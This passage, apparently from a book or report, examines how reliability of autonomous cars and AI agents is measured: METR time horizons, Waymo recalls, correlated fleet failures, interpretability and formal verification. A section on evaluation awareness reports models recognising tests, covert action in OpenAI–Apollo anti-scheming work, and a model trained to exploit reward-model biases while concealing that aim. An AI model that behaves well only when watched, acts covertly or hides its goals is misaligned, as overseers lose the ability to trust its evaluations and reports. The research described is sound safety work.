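Language-model agents have no comparable public record with a count of tasks in real use, an agreed list of harmful outcomes and a human rate for comparison. The best-known substitute comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have taken a known time to complete, and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons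 of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. METR cautioned that a later figure, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, was not robust.

The model's 16-hour horizon is the length of skilled task it completes about half the time. At 80 per cent success, its horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). One failure in five is still 800 times the rate that the invoice agent could have, and 20,000 times the taxi fleet's. An agent that did ten such tasks in a row, each depending on the last, would complete all ten about 11 per cent of the time.

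METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks would have to be for agents to complete them more reliably. A curve of that shape with a success rate of 50 per cent at 16 hours and 80 per cent at 3.1 hours reaches 99 per cent at about four minutes and 99.9 per cent at about sixteen seconds. These times are extrapolated far beyond the data, and if the 50 per cent horizon is really longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the times are shorter still. Even a perfect score on 200 tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent, by the zero-failure bound.

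METR scores whether an agent completes a task, not whether it causes harm. A coding agent that fails by writing a program that doesn't work may only waste some time, while one that finishes the job but deletes a customer database along the way may be scored as a success. The time horizon therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of harmful failures, which is the rate that matters for deployment. It is some evidence about which jobs an agent might do well enough to be worth testing properly.

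Such testing can be easier for a narrow job than for a car. Running an agent on twelve thousand old invoices with known answers costs little, and its mistakes hurt nobody. A firm could establish the one-in-4,000 limit in a few days and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. The result would cover only invoices like those in the sample. If a fraudster found a layout that the agent misreads and sent it every morning, the limit would not apply, because those failures would not occur at random.

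## Why a good record may not carry over to new conditions

An observed failure rate reflects the conditions, software version and behaviour that produced it. When one of these changes, how much of the old record still applies depends on which one changed.

### Floods, power cuts and crowds

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. It changes the failure rate through a weighted average. If $w_i$ is the share of miles that a fleet drives in condition i, and $\lambda_i$ is its failure rate in that condition, the overall rate is

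$$\lambda=\sum_i w_i\lambda_i$$

Moving to a rainier city changes the share of miles driven in each condition, and an analyst who knows the failure rate in each condition can recalculate the total. But nobody knows the rate well for a condition that made up a tiny share of the old miles. If one in 10,000 of the 271 million miles in Waymo's crash record had been on flooded roads, that would be about 27,000 miles, and a clean record over them would show only that the cars fail less than once per 9,000 flooded miles. In a city where one mile in 1,000 is flooded, such failures could add up to 0.11 per million miles to the overall rate, about half the human rate of serious-injury crashes.

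On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dates the affected software from March 2022, so the weakness may have been present throughout four years of good crash figures.

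Waymo had no finished software fix when it filed the recall in May, so it narrowed the operating domain as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. In the weighted average, this reduces the share of flooded miles towards zero and leaves the dry-road record intact. But the restrictions work only as well as someone can predict floods. A weather rule would not keep a car away from a burst water main on a sunny day, and the car would still respond wrongly to the water.

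The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was a different sort of shift, because the cars had encountered every part of it before. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and occasionally a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that employees fell behind in replying, and stalled cars caused traffic jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage, which hit nearly a third of the city. Eventually the company directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

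A record of handling isolated traffic signal outages could support the claim that a Waymo can cross an intersection with a dark signal, and that claim held up. But the record could not predict how several hundred cars would behave when signals failed across whole districts. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suggested that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

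Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks. The cars blocked traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people home, according to News Anyway, which drew on local reporting. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California to make operators show, before large-scale deployment, that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and handle surges in traffic. Waymo replied that its cars had coped with some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches. Both accounts may be true, because a planned match with marshals and road closures is easier to handle than a crowd leaving all at once. Success at the matches is therefore weak evidence that the cars can cope with such a crowd.

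In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and denied that such scenes are rare "edge cases". It gave no counts, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the letter. But the agency is right about rarity, because a fleet of thousands will often meet fire engines at work, even though a single car may go months without meeting one. Crash statistics also leave out this kind of harm, since a taxi can delay an ambulance without colliding with it.

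### A software update and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company issued a software release with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

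Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. The same day in Atlanta, one of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

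Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November the company wrote to the Austin Independent School District that updates were in place. The district, whose buses carry cameras, replied on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's letter, though some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes a car passing a bus when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused, saying its software now performed better than human drivers in these situations.

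On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but every car already had the November software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Around the same time the district lent the company seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two Waymos. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News. The latest violations were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, and a slow rollout cannot explain any of them because the software was already on every car.

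*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) presents preliminary findings on the January incident from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of this incident or of the others in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

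Waymo's driving record depends on the answers of its remote staff as well as on its software, so a change in training, workload or the wording of a prompt can alter the failure rate even if the software stays the same. Outsiders know little about the remote staff's role. Senator Edward Markey (2026), who questioned the companies, found that their policies and qualifications for remote assistants varied widely.

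### Why the fix may have missed a cause

A camera on a bus records a car going past, but not why it did. In the recalled defect, the software gave too much weight to getting out of the way. On 12 January, a person gave a wrong answer to a question the software had sent. These two failures look much the same on the bus's video. If engineers remove one of several causes, the camera records fewer cars going past, and people can easily mistake that drop for a complete fix.

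The violation count in Austin is only weak support for Waymo's claim of "material improvement". The district had recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the fix. Allowing for holidays, there were roughly five weeks of school between 17 November and 12 January, so the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Four violations with known dates occurred in that period. A fleet that had not improved would have had four or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. Waymo's claim may well be right, since the company has data on thousands of bus encounters a week.

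Early signs also pointed to more than one cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). The release identified in the recall as the cause came out in August, so it cannot explain earlier violations.

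To find a cause, investigators need to know what happened inside the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, the role of remote assistance and an explanation of the car's decision-making. Where video did not explain the car's behaviour, the agency also wanted views of what the software had perceived and planned. Waymo could answer at least some of this. Its engineers had found the August fault within weeks because the system keeps prediction and planning separate, and they could see which output had moved the car. A single network that turned camera images straight into steering commands would have given them less to inspect. Knowing part of what happened inside the system helped them repair one fault, but it did not show whether others remained.

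On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although schools were on holiday for part of that time.

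### How much a new version may inherit

Waymo could throw away its whole record at every update, but this would waste evidence, because most of the system stays the same. Keeping all of it would assume that updates never make anything worse. A simple piece of probability gives something in between. Let C be the probability, given the old record, that the old version met the target, and let φ be the probability that the new version is no worse. Then

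$$P(\text{new version meets the target})\ \geq\ C+\varphi-1$$

If an assessor is 99 per cent confident in the old version and 95 per cent confident that the update did no harm, they can start with at least 94 per cent confidence in the new version. After ten updates, each 99 per cent sure to be harmless, the minimum confidence falls from 99 to 89 per cent, unless miles driven with the newer versions have raised it.

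Most of the difficulty is in justifying φ. Engineers can support it by rerunning recorded journeys through the new software, or by arguing that an update changed only one part. The August release showed that the second argument can fail. It changed how the software predicted other road users, and this caused a fault in a courtesy feature that had worked for years. Rerunning recorded journeys would have caught the fault only if engineers had included stopped school buses and checked when the car moved off again.

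"No worse" also has to be judged separately for each claim. The August release may have reduced crashes overall and still made the cars worse around school buses, so φ could be high for the crash rate and low for the buses. Waymo reported no collisions in the bus incidents. Its reduction in serious-injury crashes has held steady across many versions, which is reasonable evidence that its process for producing updates doesn't usually raise the crash rate. An assessor may carry that broad claim forward, but the claim that cars stop properly for buses needs fresh evidence whenever an update might affect it. After August 2025, it is hard to say with confidence that any particular update can't affect how the cars behave around buses.

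Fixes for unusual conditions are updates too. After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should leave fewer cars stalled, but a car may also go ahead in some cases where it would previously have asked a person. The 7,000 crossings made under the older software are weaker evidence about those cases.

### Agents that recognise a test

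A system may also behave differently because somebody is testing it. In the 2010s, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about AI tests and often includes tests themselves.

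Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against covert action, which means deliberately hiding or distorting relevant information. They then tested the models in 26 ways not used in the training, and the rate of covert action in one of the models, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

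Much of that fall may be real, but the models' written reasoning also included statements that they were probably being tested. Covert action became less common when the researchers edited the reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more common when they edited it not to. In an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. These tests were designed to elicit misbehaviour, and an ordinary office task may contain fewer signs of a test.

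By February 2026, this problem had led Apollo Research to give no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after testing an early version. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo judged the results would provide little evidence about its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intend), according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehaviour, but this was hard to interpret for the same reason.

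All the arithmetic about clean trials assumes that the trials are a sample of normal use. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so n clean trials are worth

$$n(1-a)$$

For the invoice agent, 12,000 clean invoices showed an error rate below one in 4,000. If the agent had recognised 20.6 per cent of them as tests, the remaining invoices would support a limit of about one in 3,200, which is still tolerable. At 90 per cent recognition, the limit would be one in 400. The tester cannot easily tell these cases apart, because the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

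A test record weakened in this way still shows that the agent can do the job properly, but not that it will when it believes the job is real. Records from genuine use are better evidence of that. A firm can also build its tests from copies of real work, so that the agent has fewer signs that it is being tested. Neither helps much with the actions that matter most, such as an attempt to disable a safeguard, which nobody wants to observe for the first time in genuine use.

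### Identical copies fail together

The zero-failure calculation also assumes that failures are independent. This is nearly true of human drivers, since one person's bad habit doesn't spread to strangers. But the cars in a fleet all run much the same software, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make others fail too.

Waymo's freeway recall in July 2026 is a clear example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five such events on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, after that remedy, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo then kept the cars off freeways until it had identified the root causes. If the thirteen events had been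 scattered at random over the 38 days, the chance of seven falling on one day would be less than one in a million, but the cars had met the same obstacle and responded in the same way.

When failures come in groups, a clean record is worth less. If the average rate per trip is λ but failures arrive m at a time, the groups arrive at a rate of only λ/m, and the necessary test becomes

$$n\approx\frac{3m}{\lambda}$$

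A hundred cars that pass the same roadworks on the same morning are nearly repeating a single test. If every group of seven trips counts as only one test, the taxi fleet that needed 300,000 clean trips would need 2.1 million.

Failures that happen together also do more harm, because people plan emergency capacity around averages. If 1,000 cars each ask a remote assistant one question an hour, and each answer takes a minute, about 17 assistants are busy on average, and a staff of 25 seems generous. But if a power cut makes all the cars ask at once, the last one waits 40 minutes in the road. The Next Web reports that a single malfunction stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan in April 2026. A shared model can similarly cause trading agents to sell at the same time.

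The Austin police had cited human drivers more than 7,000 times for passing school buses, and Waymo 24 times, but about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The police compared Waymo to a single driver, which made it a persistent offender. That is a little unfair, since its cars were on many more streets than any one person could be. But treating Waymo as one driver is right when deciding how to correct it, because citing one car changes nothing in the others until somebody changes the software.

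A software update changes every car in the fleet. Waymo installed its November fix in 3,067 vehicles in twelve days, faster than any campaign could retrain that many human drivers. The August release had spread the same way, and the first known failure followed within days of its broad deployment. An operator that gives each new version to a few cars first, and waits long enough for them to encounter school buses, roadworks and heavy rain, can keep m small while it finds out what the update has broken.

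## Inspecting how navigation models choose their routes

Crash records and test scores show what an agent did. Researchers can also examine what a trained model has learned and how it picks its next action, which might expose a fault before it causes harm. Navigation suits this work because researchers can check the model against a known street map or maze. Most of the models studied so far are tiny compared with those in commercial products, and nearly all ran only in simulation.

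### A taxi model without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model could learn the streets of Manhattan from directions alone. Using the start and end points of real taxi rides, they generated routes across a map of 4,580 intersections and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained three transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next direction. The first learned from shortest routes, the second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to roughly imitate traffic, and the third from random wandering.

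All three models did very well on the usual measures. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time on trips absent from its training data. The researchers also fitted a probe, a simple statistical model used to predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers its parts produce as it runs). In the shortest-route model, the probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 91 per cent of the time. An operator could reasonably have started a trial on the basis of these figures.

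A variant of Connect Four shows why testing one move at a time can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. To tell two boards apart, a tester has to look far enough ahead for a column to fill up on one board but not the other.

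Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The first compares different routes to the same corner, such as north then east and east then north. A taxi can take the same onward routes either way, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The second takes two different corners and checks whether the model can identify routes that are possible from one but not the other. A perfect score on either test is 1.

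| Routes used in training | Same corner, same onward routes | Different corners told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the model trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's actual streets.

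To create detours, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The shortest-route model was trained on routes averaging about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would have included at least one. About a third of trips failed, so on this rough estimate a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. At a 10 per cent chance, both models trained on shortest routes completed fewer than one trip in ten.

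Press accounts differ slightly from the paper. In Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?*, Vafa says that closing 1 per cent of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67. The experiment in the paper forced turns rather than closing streets, and the shortest-route model scored 69 per cent with random detours and 66 per cent with the legal turns it rated least likely. The article also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the wandering model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the researchers randomly overrode half of its turns.

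An operator choosing a model by route length would therefore have picked a fragile one over the robust one. The robust model's advantage probably comes from the variety in its training. It was also larger than the shortest-route model and was trained on about thirty times as many routes. But the model trained on altered street lengths was just as large as the robust one and had ten times as many training routes as the shortest-route model, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model did. The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games broke down as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games continued to play almost perfectly.

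The probe's 91 per cent should be treated with as much suspicion as the route scores. It shows that the network contains information about the taxi's position, but the network may not use that information consistently when choosing a turn.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by testing what a model relies on when it learns a new task from little data. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force from the two masses and the distance between them. The formulas that best matched the model's answers made no physical sense, and they differed across all five samples of solar systems. The task was feasible, since a comparison model that was directly given the masses and positions recovered the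 true law every time.

Their work on Othello suggests an explanation. When they trained models to reconstruct the current board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still implied the correct list of legal moves. To predict the next move, the models had needed only enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal. A route model could similarly learn which turns are legal without learning how the streets connect. A conventional satnav avoids the problem because its makers give it a map and a search procedure, which is a good reason to use one where an accurate map exists.

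### Wrong goals in games and mazes

A model can have the skills its makers wanted and still pursue a goal they didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before. Another agent, trained to find cheese in the top right corner of mazes, kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

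During training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so an operator could not have told from the scores which goal the agent had learned. The operator would have seen an agent that reliably collected coins. This kind of failure can do more damage than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can travel a long way towards the wrong goal instead of getting stuck.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But designers can only break a coincidence they have noticed, and listing everything that happens to go together in millions of miles of recorded driving is much harder than spotting that a coin is always on the right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization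 via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore explored a training method that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A corner-seeking agent does worst in the rare mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, so the method should give those mazes more weight without anyone having to pick them out.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze networks, which had trained with cheese in a five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent, so a short test might have suggested that it had learned the right goal. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close by.

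About halfway through, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers found eleven channels whose numbers, or activations, marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

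This control was only partial. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked its location. An engineer who disabled the eleven channels therefore could not assume that the goal had been removed.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Work published in 2025 went beyond finding a network's goal and traced how a network plans a route. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Some networks play it well although nobody built a planning procedure into them. They also do better when made to wait before the first move, which suggests planning but could have another cause. Performance alone doesn't show whether such a network plans or relies on many rules of thumb.

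Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to decode from the activations for each square how the agent would next step onto that square and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate.

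They then tested whether the agent used these plans. In 200 levels with a short path and a long one, they added activation patterns from the probes to make the network represent the long path. Edits to the network's last layer made the agent take the long path and solve the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. When they edited the planned route of a box instead, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. This is much better evidence that the agent uses its plans than a probe alone provides, because editing the plans changed what the agent did.

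In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and could read its plans directly from individual channels. Of the 96 channels, 59 represented future paths. Erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the share of levels solved, compared with a 10.5 per cent drop for the other 37. They also found the weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They reasoned that strengthening these weights would help the network hold longer paths. After they multiplied the weights by 1.4, a network trained only on ten-by-ten boards solved a forty-by-forty level.

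That result comes close to what an operator would want from inspection, because knowledge of the mechanism led to a successful prediction about conditions the network had never met. But it covers only a single large level in one game, and the researchers could not label 21 of the channels and call their account partial. Knowing how a network plans also does not show how often its plans are wrong. Researchers attempt similar work, called circuit tracing, on language models, which are vastly larger.

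### Proof for every input in a range

Inspection can find a mechanism without ruling out exceptions to it. Formal verification can rule them out if the network is small enough and someone can state precisely what the network must never do.

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For example, a simple network might have one input, x, and two ReLUs, one receiving x and the other −x, and output their sum. An engineer can prove with two short calculations that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is zero or positive, the second ReLU outputs zero, so the network outputs x. If x is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, so the network outputs −x. Neither x nor −x can exceed 1 in this range. These calculations cover every value in the range, whereas testing a thousand values would leave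 gaps between them.

A larger network works the same way. Once the solver fixes which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to simple linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether any input in the range gives a forbidden output. The difficulty is the number of combinations. For 300 ReLUs there are

$$2^{300}\approx 2\times 10^{90}$$

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids nearly all of them. The solver searches for a counterexample, starting from trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairing the violations one by one. Only when the same unit has needed five repairs does it split the problem into two cases, one with that unit active and one with it inactive. It also calculates limits on each unit's input, and a unit whose input is always positive within those limits needs no split. If the solver runs out of cases without finding a counterexample,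 the property holds throughout the range.

The researchers tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to report that there is no conflict. The original design was a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had explored replacing the table with 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together needed less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on tests that included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of those encounters had ended badly, the zero-failure bound would only support the claim that at most about one in 500,000 encounters would.

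For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the system never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. In more than four days of computing, they proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. The solver also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the researchers said retraining would address it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property had been too strict.

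The solver checked the advice, which does not prove that two aircraft will not collide. A proof about collisions would also need a model of how both aircraft move after the advice is given. The proof also does not cover a faulty sensor that reports the wrong distance. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that the solver's answers were not fully guaranteed, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. Retraining a network changes its weights, so the proof has to be done again.

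The size of network a solver can handle depends heavily on the range of inputs it has to cover. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to a particular input could alter a network's advice. Checking changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds, while checking changes of up to 0.1 on the same network took four hours.

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest with 25 sets of problems, ranging from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A typical image problem asks whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its label. Proving that a car never overlooks a pedestrian would be much harder, because someone would have to define every arrangement of pixels that counts as a pedestrian. The contest also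 leaves out the vehicle's movement, although one of the competing tools, CORA, can separately check a network that controls how a car keeps its distance. Another tool, NNV, has a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The next contest again compared tools on speed and on the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026, an operator can realistically hope for a strong proof about a small controller with a few inputs, or a narrow proof about a much larger image network. For a driving system or a language-model agent, verifying a simple monitor that can override the network may be more practical.

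### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It is far larger than an ACAS Xu network, and its makers can't write down the correct movement for every scene and instruction. Researchers have therefore tried to interpret and steer these models rather than prove properties of them.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced a way to change a robot's behaviour as it works by altering the model's activations, without retraining. They tested it on two models, OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical robot arm. This extends the maze experiments to real machinery, but Häon and colleagues say that such methods fall far short of classical robotics, where engineers have explicit equations for how the arm moves. *Mechanistic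 Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used interpretability to find the parts of a model relevant to a new task and retrain only those.

Inspection can also help engineers decide what to repair. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup, they can't tell from its success rate whether it misunderstood the instruction or understood it but moved wrongly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover the link between words and objects with more than 99 per cent success, and attributes the fault to a later part of the model, which produces movements. More training on object names would probably not fix that. As with the taxi model, information that a probe could read did not ensure the right action.

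*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines what happens inside two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, when the wording of an instruction changes. One of its methods, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another to find where a difference begins to affect the result. The paper also describes a warning from Grant and colleagues, who studied five robot models, against the common shortcut of averaging a model's activations across the parts of its input before analysing them. The averaged activations could be reconstructed accurately, which made the analysis look sound, but the averaging had destroyed information the robot needed to act.

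## Inspecting how language-model agents reach decisions

Researchers can look for evidence of how a language-model agent reaches decisions in its activations and in its written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or act. Activations, which researchers also examined and edited in the maze and Sokoban networks, are part of the computation itself. Changing them can therefore show what caused an output, but people cannot read them directly. Written reasoning is readable but may leave out whatever determined the output.

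### Tracing how a model picks its next word

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' outputs using 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked at the texts that activated a feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas". The second network reproduces the outputs imperfectly, so for each prompt they also recorded the remaining error, which nobody can interpret.

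They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others, and which ones made the next word more likely. This gave them a graph of causes, which they pruned and simplified by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A second path ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

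The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, the researchers changed activations in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The same method showed that the model sometimes plans ahead in verse. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active as possible rhymes for "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

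Lindsey and colleagues judged that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph also accounts for only one word of output, while an agent handling an invoice may write hundreds of words.

Lindsey and colleagues also used their method on a model that its developers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this aim secret. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of 100 cases when the same text appeared outside a conversation. The model had an odd habit of following a poem with a rhyme about having written it, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent. Another habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, arose mostly through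 other paths. As with the cheese channels in the maze network, disabling the bias features would have weakened the hidden aim without removing it. They warn that their method could very easily miss computation that matters for safety.

### Reading words that a model has not written

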